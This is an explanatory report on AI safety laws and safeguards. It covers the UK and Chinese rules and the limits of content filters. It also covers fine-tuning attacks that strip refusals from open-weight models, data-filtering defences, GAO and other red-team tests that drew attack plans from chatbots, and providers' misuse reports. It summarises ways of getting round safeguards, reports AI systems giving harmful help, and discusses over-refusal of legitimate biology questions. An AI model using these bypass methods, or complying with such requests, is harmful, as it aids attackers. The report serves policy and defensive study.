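The UK's Online Safety Act was written for search engines and services where users share content. It covers chatbots that belong to either group, and Ofcom, the regulator, treats AI-generated posts on social media like any other posts. Some chatbots fall outside both groups. The DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a stand-alone chatbot that writes its own answers, doesn't search the live internet and doesn't let users share the results.

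Ofcom investigated X over the sexualised Grok pictures but decided in early February not to investigate xAI, which provides the separate Grok app, according to the copyright research centre CREATe. The same picture from the same model could therefore have different legal consequences depending on which product was used to make it.

Parliament has given ministers the power to close the gap, and the government is consulting on how to use it from 8 December 2026 until 26 January 2027. Regulations are due later in 2027. Until then, a company can't tell whether a British user's chat is covered without checking which features the chatbot has.

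### China: a law with a pass mark

China has gone furthest in turning legal rules into tests. Its Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They forbid content that promotes overthrowing the socialist system, harms national security or encourages discrimination. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

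The numbers come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 risks. Eight are mainly political or concern content such as pornography and terrorism, and nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider prepares the following materials and has to reach these scores:

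| Material | Minimum size | Updated at least | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | Weekly | None |
| Questions that test content | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | Monthly | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500, covering 17 risks | Monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | Monthly | At most 5% refused |

Assessors sample at least 1,000 of the content questions and at least 300 from each of the last two sets. The standard also bars providers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of the material sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

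The library needs 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each type of discrimination. These total 2,500, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 7,500. The standard also calls for checking what users type with keywords, classifiers or other means. Users who repeatedly enter forbidden material can lose access.

The last row of the table shows the only rule described here that limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions. A Chinese provider can't pass by refusing everything about politics, because the test questions that a model is expected to answer must include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

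#### What the pass mark misses

A pass mark of 95% on 300 questions allows 15 wrong answers, which can all concern one risk. If the questions are spread evenly over the 17 risks, each risk gets about 18. A model that answered 15 of the 18 questions on terrorism and refused all the others would pass. A model with a true refusal rate of only 93% would also pass by chance about one time in ten.

The provider also builds the question banks itself. For training, the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. A model trained this way will probably do better on familiar questions than on new wordings of them, which is the usual flaw of a static test. The standard also requires monitoring for malicious inputs but sets no success rate against an attacker who adapts.

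The tests also can't distinguish an honest answer from an evasive one. Suppose a user asks about a famine that historians blame on government policy. A refusal would count against the model if the question is in the set the model is supposed to answer. A frank answer might count as "harming the national image", one of the listed risks. A vague reply about bad weather would pass both tests. The standard asks providers to reduce errors, but it measures accuracy against "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and sets no pass mark for it. A provider therefore has an incentive to train the model to give approved answers, and the model's refusal rate would not show that this had happened.

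The Chinese rules could affect users outside China. The 90% score applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so the provider has to train much of the required behaviour into the model. The question sets must also cover every language the service supports. Unlike a keyword filter on a Chinese website, trained behaviour remains wherever the company offers the same model, possibly in English as well as Chinese.

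The standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its name indicates. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions says compliance becomes close to compulsory when regulators use the standard to assess services, and the document's introduction says it supports filing and registration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, finds it unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts amid "cutthroat competition". Some of the companies assessed against the standard helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

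### When a filter can apply the law

A filter can apply a legal rule exactly only if the material it checks contains everything needed to decide the case. Known child sexual abuse images come close to meeting this condition. Someone with legal authority has already examined each image and added its fingerprint to a database, so the filter only has to determine whether a new upload is the same picture.

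Murray told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026) that Ofcom now recommends this kind of matching for terrorist material and for more services, including pornography sites that host users' uploads. The new codes can't take effect before mid-January 2027, because Parliament has 40 days to object and a further 21 days must pass after Ofcom issues them.

Even this rule can flag innocent images. The simple 64-bit image fingerprint described earlier treats fewer than ten differences as a match. If the bits of unrelated pictures were like coin tosses, two such pictures would match about once in 565 million comparisons. At that rate, if a service compared every upload with a million known images, about 0.18% of innocent uploads would match at least one, or nearly 18,000 out of 10 million. This is a technical error that better engineering can reduce. A longer fingerprint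 makes accidental matches much rarer, and a person can check the remaining ones before anyone calls the police.

The codes also recommend technology for finding abuse images that nobody has identified before. This kind of filter has to classify an image by its content, as the image classifiers do, and it will make mistakes that checking a database can't resolve.

#### Truth and intent

Defamation depends on whether a statement is true, which the text alone doesn't show. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write: "Councillor Hart took £20,000 from the builder who won the school contract." This would be important local news if Hart took the money, but publishing it if the claim is false could ruin an innocent person and lead to a lawsuit.

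The words are the same in both cases, so a filter has to treat both alike, as it does with photo requests that differ only in consent. A search tool might find a court record that settles some cases, but the most valuable accusations are often those nobody has published yet.

Whether a message is incitement also depends on the speaker's intent and the circumstances. In the United States, the government can generally punish a call to break the law only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. "Go to the depot tonight and burn it down" might be a line in a play or a message to an angry crowd outside the depot. The rest of the conversation can help a filter tell which it is, but a user who wants the message for the crowd can claim it is for a play.

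Lawmakers can sometimes replace the missing fact with a record. The Take It Down Act relies on the victim's request. For systems made to produce intimate images, the EU's preamble calls for reliable ways to collect and demonstrate consent. A filter can check that such a record exists, but not whether someone forged it. No comparable record exists to show whether a claim about Councillor Hart is true.

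#### Two countries, one leaflet

A user might ask for a leaflet that argues peacefully for Tibetan independence. China's standard lists incitement of separatism as a risk, and under that standard models should refuse at least 95% of such questions. The First Amendment protects the leaflet in the United States.

A company that operates in both countries could set the filter by region, so that it refuses in Shanghai and answers in Chicago. This depends on knowing the user's location accurately, and travellers and people using a virtual private network (VPN) will get the wrong rule. The company also has to decide how to handle a Chinese student in Chicago who plans to email the leaflet home.

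The alternative is to refuse everywhere, which breaks neither law because American law allows the leaflet but doesn't require a private company to write it. Refusing everywhere also costs less than maintaining two versions, so a strict rule in one large market can spread to places where nobody voted for it. A regional filter is the better choice for a company that sells in both markets, because its mistakes affect fewer people.

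### Have the duties improved the safeguards?

The clearest evidence comes from Britain, though most of it concerns websites rather than chatbots. Most major pornography services now check ages or restrict access from the UK, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom tightens online safety enforcement across major platforms*. Enforcement probably helped. In a March bulletin, Ofcom (2026) reported a £1.35 million fine against one company for lacking effective age checks and said it had closed investigations where providers took steps to leave the UK market.

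*UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running summary of developments by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that nine months into the children's duties, Ofcom could see no significant improvement and called this "concerning". Griffiths (2026) wrote in an open letter to companies that August, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, that children continued to be exposed to harm.

These findings are compatible because a company can install an age check and an inspector can see it, while a child's exposure also depends on every other site and service. In Ofcom's research on AI and traditional search, 20.3% of searches for pornography returned links to sites that appeared to have neither age checks nor UK blocking. For gore, the figure was 29.8%. The researchers tested developer interfaces, so children using the ordinary products may see different results.

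It is too early to judge most of the duties on generative AI itself. The EU ban has applied for only a few days, and California's annual reporting duty doesn't start until 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in the month SB 243 took effect, but the company had already faced months of public pressure over teenagers' use of ChatGPT, so the timing doesn't prove that the law caused the rollout.

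Much of what the laws require is, by design, documentation. This has some value because a company has to test something before it can describe the result, and outsiders learned of the racial gap in OpenAI's abuse-image classifier only because the company published the figures. But when a report lists protocols without failure rates, readers learn little about how well the protocols work.

Industry groups object to more detailed duties. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1119, another bill on companion chatbots, records that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its obligations "overly prescriptive and burdensome". TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill overlaps with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that start-ups would bear disproportionate costs. The start-up complaint is the strongest, because a large company can spread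 the cost of a compliance team over many more users.

The EU defends its ban as proportionate because general services need only "reasonable and adequate" measures. This leaves companies free to choose their methods, which is sensible while the methods are changing so fast. But a company may not learn what counts as "adequate" until a regulator decides that its filter falls short. None of these laws yet requires a published failure rate for each type of harm, measured by someone outside the company and with attackers who adapt. Such a rate would reduce the uncertainty without prescribing a keyword list.

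## What protection is left when users can retrain the model or hold its weights?

Nearly all the safeguards described so far depend on a company running the model on its own computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run or change it themselves. Of the nine measures in the table near the start, only preference tuning is stored in the weights. Whoever runs the model decides whether to install filters. The developer has no account to suspend, doesn't see the conversations, and can't recall the file.

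How much protection is lost depends on who runs the model. A clinic that builds a patient chatbot on an open model has good reason to add a guard model and a detector for planted instructions, and its patients may be as well protected as ChatGPT's users. Someone who wants to make malware or fake nudes leaves the filters out, as users of Stable Diffusion could from the start. Openness therefore mostly weakens the defences against malicious users, and what protection remains against them depends on how hard it is to change the weights.

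### A little further training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Businesses use it to teach a model their house style or the vocabulary of their trade. It can take very little computing, because a popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

new weights = W + B × A

If W is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, B might be 4,096 by 8 and A might be 8 by 4,096. The user then trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4% as many.

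Fine-tuning can easily remove refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, who later led the work on shallow refusals, and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's paid service. This cost less than 20 cents, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Another group fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples and reported a 95% success rate. Both models have since been superseded, but later work has found the same weakness in newer ones.

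Even harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety training, and as few as 100 can be enough, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). The effect depends heavily on which examples are used. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 study by He and colleagues, who picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal states or in the training updates they produced. After training on 100 of these, a small Llama-2 model complied with over 70% of harmful test requests, compared with under 20% after training on 100 random examples.

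*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in three speech-processing models. Jailbreak success rose from below 10% to as much as 87.12%. The highest figure again came from harmless data selected for its closeness to harmful data, so a business that fine-tunes on its own customer calls should expect a smaller increase.

Harmless training could have this effect because ordinary fine-tuning examples all start by helping, which makes a helpful opening more likely. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, so the odds of refusal are 99 to 1. If training makes a helpful opening 20 times as likely relative to a refusal, the odds become 99 to 20 and the refusal rate falls to 83%. If it becomes 100 times as likely, the model refuses slightly less than half the time. Changing the opening is often enough to make the model comply, because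 safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

### Fine-tuning as a paid service

Several companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The provider can then check the training file, test the tuned model before the customer uses it, and keep filtering and logging afterwards. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it ran customers' files through its Moderation API and a second checker based on GPT-4.

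The provider can also intervene in the training, for instance by mixing refusals into the customer's data, or repair the model afterwards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods need central control over fine-tuning, so they don't work for weights that people have already downloaded.

Checking the training file catches plainly harmful examples, but it can't catch harmless data that happens to weaken refusals. Attackers can also disguise their data. *Safety Offset Learning* describes an attack that encodes harmful requests and answers so that each example looks innocent. Another attack, from 2026, leaves the opening refusal in place and changes what follows, which defeats defences that protect only the first tokens. Davies, Winsor and colleagues used harmless-looking data to get past the detection on OpenAI's service (*Fundamental limitations in defending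 LLM finetuning APIs*, 2025).

This is much the same problem as a harmful task split into innocent parts. Testing the finished model helps, but an attacker can train it to misbehave only when it sees a phrase the tester doesn't know. Even so, a paid service is much easier to defend than a downloaded model, because the provider still sees how the customer uses the model and can switch it off.

### Training meant to survive tampering

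If refusals come off so easily, developers can try to train models in which they don't. One method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates attackers during safety training. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise:

loss on ordinary tasks at θ + λ × average harmful ability at attack(θ)

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, and λ sets how much the post-attack term counts. The developer therefore trains for how the model behaves after an attack as well as before it.

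*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested TAR in the biosecurity setting against 26 attacks that varied the data, the training method and the learning rate (the size of each update). Most ran for 500 training steps. TAR did better than earlier safeguards, most of which failed, but its protection was uneven against LoRA-style methods and against learning rates that the simulation hadn't covered. Later testers found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

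Hossain and colleagues ran a much broader test on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences, including TAR and Circuit Breakers. They tried nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant but incoherent model is of little use to a criminal. They scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was.

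For all 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. This is a worst case, but it is the right one to plan for because someone who holds the weights can privately try as many settings as they like. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models. The most damaging method was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak-style prompts.

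These defences have a similar history to the twelve that adaptive attacks broke. Papers proposing them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but in a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best result that outside testers could confirm was several hundred steps.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model can produce dangerous information. Developers can therefore filter such information out of the training data.

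O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, tested this with biology. Their filter worked in two stages, much like the cheaper cascades that screen chat traffic:

1. A word list flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. More than 91% of documents passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

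The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of those in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase cut the share removed there to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, with no visible loss on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Their resistance was more than ten times that of the best earlier methods. Harmless fine-tuning didn't give them the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers.

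*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a smaller effect at Anthropic. Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's score on harmful knowledge by 33% relative to random guessing, while preserving its useful abilities. If guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 40%, a cut of that size would lower the model's score to 35%, so it would still have much of the harmful knowledge.

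#### What filtering doesn't prevent

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of 10,000 steps on the *Deep Ignorance* model would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The test questions and documents they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. How much of it an attacker would need is unknown.

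An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. In tests, filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer, and an agent with web search routinely finds such passages if they are public. Adding Circuit Breakers to the filtered model blocked this attack, but no tested defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied text.

Filtering training data also seems to work much better for facts than for behaviour. A model needs precise information to explain a laboratory method, but it can be abusive without having read any particular document. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. A developer worried about harassment or scams would gain little from filtering.

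### The protein test

Specialised biology models are harder to safeguard because developers usually publish their weights. Filtering has been the main protection for several of them, but most have none. Epoch AI, a research group, found safeguards on 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other biological models it surveyed.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published the test by Maiwald and colleagues, which covers models that learn patterns in proteins the way a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the proteins in a public database and others on the same database with different sets of viral proteins removed.

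Filtering mainly weakened the models on viral proteins. In a test of predicting the effects of mutations, going from the smallest to the largest model improved the filtered versions only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Bigger models lost more from filtering, which is encouraging because they are the more capable ones. The losses were uneven across virus families, though. In a test of predicting missing parts of proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss among the better-sampled families.

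The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The dollar figures for the two smaller models are calculated from the study's measurements and its assumptions about chip speed and price.

| Model size | Computing to recover (billion billion calculations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 | $1 |
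| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

AISI's own summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls the method effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The cost of restoring the filtered capability rises with model size, so filtering may protect larger models better. If the cost grew in proportion to size, restoring the capability in a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost roughly $47,000 to $79,000. That would stop a hobbyist but not a state or a well-funded group, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far. Getting the data wasn't an obstacle here, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

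These figures call for caution because the researchers trained each version only once, and because better prediction on viral proteins isn't the same as the ability to make a dangerous virus. They also tried only one kind of fine-tuning, so an attack that needs fewer resources may exist.

The skill needed to undo these protections is also falling. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, used fine-tuning to restore some abilities that filtering had removed from a model of DNA. In a later case study in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, someone with no expertise in biology did something similar over a weekend with the help of a coding agent, which never refused. A hosted model's safeguards can fail to stop it from helping someone retrain an open model, because each step looks like ordinary programming.

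### How far behind are the open models?

Removing safeguards matters most when open models can do things that, until recently, only closed models could do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

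Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public tests. In cybersecurity, the AISI blog reports a gap of four to seven months for two recent open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

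If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in March, an open model might have it by summer or autumn. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would give defenders only those months to prepare, unless the open model's developer removed the ability first. The gap between closed and open models is an average across many skills, and most of what these models can do isn't dangerous, though some of it already is. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

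Some open-weight developers take precautions. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The model seems to differ from its predecessor mostly in its later training, so the reduction was probably made there too. In other models, changes made at that stage have been the easiest to undo by fine-tuning.

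### Should developers still publish the weights?

One argument for open models is that the experiments that found a refusal direction, showed how shallow refusals are and measured tampering all needed access to weights. Open models also help scientists whom filters block by mistake. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked about a method for removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, while four leading open models answered. A colleague who knows the field graded the best of those answers at 85%, above the 75% he gave the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question graded by one person, but the refusal is consistent with the high false-refusal rates in biology described earlier.

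Privacy is another reason. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and keep patient records there, whereas a hosted service has to process the records and may store them to watch for misuse. Users of an open model also don't depend on a few companies that can raise prices, change a filter overnight or withdraw a model. This independence matters more as people rely on AI for more of their work.

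The main argument for restricting the release of model weights is that a release can't be undone, even if someone later discovers new dangers in the model. A provider can block a jailbreak of its hosted chatbot for everyone, but anyone who removes an open model's safeguards can share the modified copy, so only one person needs the skill. If removing a safeguard costs $80 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is less than a cent per person.

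Keeping weights private isn't a complete answer either. A company that withholds its weights achieves little if a comparable model is already open. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) also raises the possibility that agents will learn to recreate closed biology tools from published descriptions.

The risk of a new open release should be judged against what people can already download. A model that is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro in every dangerous field adds very little risk, and the benefits of openness easily justify publishing it. The risk outweighs those benefits for a model that would be the first open one to give serious help with a biological weapon, because no current method reliably stops a determined user from accessing that ability.

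For a model with a few dangerous abilities, the developer can compromise by publishing a version trained without the riskiest material and hosting the full version for vetted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part from the public copy. Most people would lose nothing they use, while independent virologists would lose the most. Anyone who has the missing data could still train the public version on it, so the most sensitive data would also need controls.

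## What happened when the products on sale were tested or misused?

A company that hosts its own model keeps the filters, accounts and logs that it would give up by publishing the weights. In 2026, outside testers tested these safeguards in finished products by asking chatbots for help that their providers forbid. The companies also published cases of people who sought such help intending to use it.

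### Four chatbots and a government watchdog

The GAO, which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November. Each took less than 12 hours to give GAO investigators information that could help someone plan an attack. Every platform's safeguards also reacted at some point, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts.

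The agency picked these four platforms because they were the most used in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026), a blog post on the agency's summary. After talking to experts, the agency chose two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-ups based on each platform's replies, using common ways of getting round safeguards, and succeeded on all four.

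These results show how static and adaptive tests differ on products that anyone can buy. If the investigators had stopped after the prewritten prompts, they would have reported four perfect scores. They had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a result, but every test took less than half that time.

The 12 hours can't be compared directly with the times the UK AI Security Institute reports for its experts. The Institute's testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, whereas the GAO needed only one plan from each platform.

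#### What "viable" meant

The GAO called the information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it, according to Brinsa. Police, traffic or the weather could still stop an attack.

The investigators checked the information with a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also visited the suggested locations, confirmed that suggested materials were on sale, and looked up whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. They didn't build or attack anything, and they couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

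Some details in the plans were wrong. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one platform put roads in the wrong place and that investigators at another site found walls blocking the view. These mistakes make the plans worse, but an attacker could find them by visiting the site, as the investigators did.

None of the underlying information was new. The GAO is concerned that the platforms assembled it into a plan within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. That is plausible, but "weeks or months" is the agency's judgement. All four tests used a chatbot, so they did not measure how long the work takes people using a search engine.

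#### Why the results don't rank the companies

The GAO labelled the platforms A to D and didn't publish which company each letter stands for. A ranking would mean little even with the names, because two platforms faced one scenario and two faced the other, so a worse result might reflect only the scenario. The investigators also tested each platform just once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

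The four successes show that ordinary-looking customers can get past the safeguards of all four products, but four tests give only a rough idea of how often they would. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of working, all four would still succeed about one time in 16.

#### What the companies replied

Anthropic told the GAO it doesn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but couldn't verify it. Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

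According to ABC News, all four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The GAO removed specific results from the public version and shared its findings with the companies on request, which should help them block the approaches that worked. But their models may still be vulnerable to other approaches, so a fair retest would need investigators to improvise again.

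Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks.

### Three bad answers in 325

By Brinsa's account of OpenAI's reply, the company also said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. The GAO still got the information it wanted from ChatGPT, even though a 0.9% failure rate would look excellent in a system card.

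One possible explanation is that three bad answers were enough. If each answer independently had a 0.9% chance of breaking the policy, the chance that at least one of 325 answers broke it would be about 95%. A long conversation gives the user many chances, and they need to keep only the answers that help.

The other possibility is that the useful information was spread across several answers, each of which complied with the policy. Suppose someone asks when a jewellery shop closes, how its type of alarm works and how long the police usually take to arrive. A new shop owner might ask all three questions. A reviewer who saw each exchange separately would probably pass every answer, but a reviewer who read the whole conversation, including an earlier remark about needing money by Friday, might not.

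Brinsa leans towards the second explanation, but the count alone can't show which is correct. The difference matters because a better output filter could catch the three bad answers, but only a monitor that considers the whole conversation could catch a plan built from acceptable answers. OpenAI also graded the answers against its own policy, which may allow things that the GAO counted as helpful to an attacker.

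### Teenagers and longer attacks

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test of ten chatbots. Their researchers posed as 13-year-olds and tried 18 scenarios about planning violence. About 75% of the responses gave actionable help.

That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.9% because the two have different denominators. A tester who asks about violence from the start will get a higher share of bad answers than an investigator who spends hours on background questions. The graders also differed, since a campaign group judged other companies' products and OpenAI judged its own.

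An average over ten products is also of little use to a parent choosing one. If every chatbot gave the same number of responses and two never helped, the other eight would have helped in about 94% of theirs.

By posing as children, the researchers tested how a chatbot treats someone who seems to be a child, which isn't quite the same as testing age prediction. OpenAI's age estimates rely on usage history, and a newly created test account would have little of it.

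OpenAI has since announced a stricter rule for teenagers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will share less information that could be misused when recent chats show warning signs of violence. The company is working to apply the same limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without such signs. This avoids having to judge a teenager's intent, which is difficult, but the protection then depends on the age estimate.

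ChatGPT will also give all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, less detail about past mass attacks, even if it is available elsewhere online. Historians and journalists will lose some legitimate help as a result. The GAO's finding gives OpenAI a reasonable case for the change, because a chatbot can save an attacker time by collecting public facts.

In July, Cisco tested 15 models with attacks that continued over several turns. The attacks succeeded 8% of the time against the most resistant model and 88% of the time against the least resistant. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if customers conclude that models need outside protection. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, but it doesn't explain why some models did so much better than others.

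Choosing the most resistant model protects a business well against casual abuse but much less against someone who keeps trying, because even an 8% success rate is likely to let a persistent attacker through eventually.

### Who the companies caught

The people in these tests didn't intend to hurt anyone, but gunmen have also used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to authorities cited by ABC News. This alone doesn't show how much difference the AI made.

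Providers' threat reports contain more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware sellers, propaganda institutions and ordinary criminals. One case involved a network of fake dating apps, and others systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

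#### A rocket test in Yemen

A provider can be late to stop misuse, as a weapons case from Yemen shows. Users in Houthi-controlled northern Yemen tried to develop advanced missiles with Claude's help. Free Press Journal's *Yemen Weapons Cell Tied To Houthis Used Claude AI For Missile Guidance* (2026) reports that their work included guidance software, and that Anthropic disrupted six operations involving weapons development, intelligence and procurement across Yemen, China and Russia.

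Anthropic identified and blocked the Yemeni accounts, but only after the users had tested a guided rocket. The company knows the test failed because the users came back to ask Claude what had gone wrong (El Deeb, 2026, *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*). As far as Anthropic could tell, the users never fielded a working device.

Anthropic didn't name the users, and the link to the Houthis is based mainly on the users' location. A member of the Houthis' political bureau called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the group would rely on open sources to develop weapons.

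A content filter might understandably miss this work. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so rocket guidance is outside their scope. Much of the code also resembles code for a civilian drone. The strongest evidence of the work's purpose may come from the project as a whole, which a filter on single exchanges doesn't examine.

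#### Biology, espionage and propaganda

*Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) reports that Anthropic also broke up a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukraine and attempts to use Claude to develop biological weapons. The biology cases are harder to interpret than that description suggests, because the chikungunya grant proposal described earlier could have come from a scientist with a legitimate purpose. Blocking it therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic stopped a weapon.

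Influence campaigns are even harder to detect from single requests, because a post that praises a country breaks no rule. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. OpenAI's investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and followed them to a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. They also found efforts to hide the operators' Russian origins.

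OpenAI banned the accounts after the campaign became public, though the campaign seems to have reached only small audiences. The deception was about who the writers were. An investigator can check that by looking at a website or tracing an author, which is impossible for a filter that processes only a draft post.

#### No cases with the newest models?

Anthropic reports that the misuse cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that only one involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. That case was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission.

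The absence of cases involving Fable is mildly encouraging at best. Its stricter filters may partly explain it, but Fable 5 launched only in June, so attackers had access to it for at most three of the nine months the report covers. They may also have preferred cheaper models that refused less, or used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

### What the threat reports can't count

A company can report only the misuse that it finds, and it doesn't have to publish everything it finds. Roughly:

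cases in a report = cases that happened × share detected × share published

The number of cases in a company's misuse report doesn't show how much misuse occurred. Suppose a report describes 20 cases, half of the 40 the company detected. If the company detects 80% of misuse, there were 50 cases in total, but if it detects 2%, there were 2,000. A rise from one report to the next could mean more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

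Anthropic says its cases are notable and novel examples rather than typical ones. The report has 37 pages on cyber operations and four on scams and fraud. That is a sensible way to describe new threats but a poor guide to how common each one is.

The company also tries to estimate "uplift", or how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it, based on the speed, scale and depth of the operation. Investigators can see what an attacker did with Claude, but they have to guess what the attacker would have done without it, so these estimates are much less certain than the descriptions of the cases.

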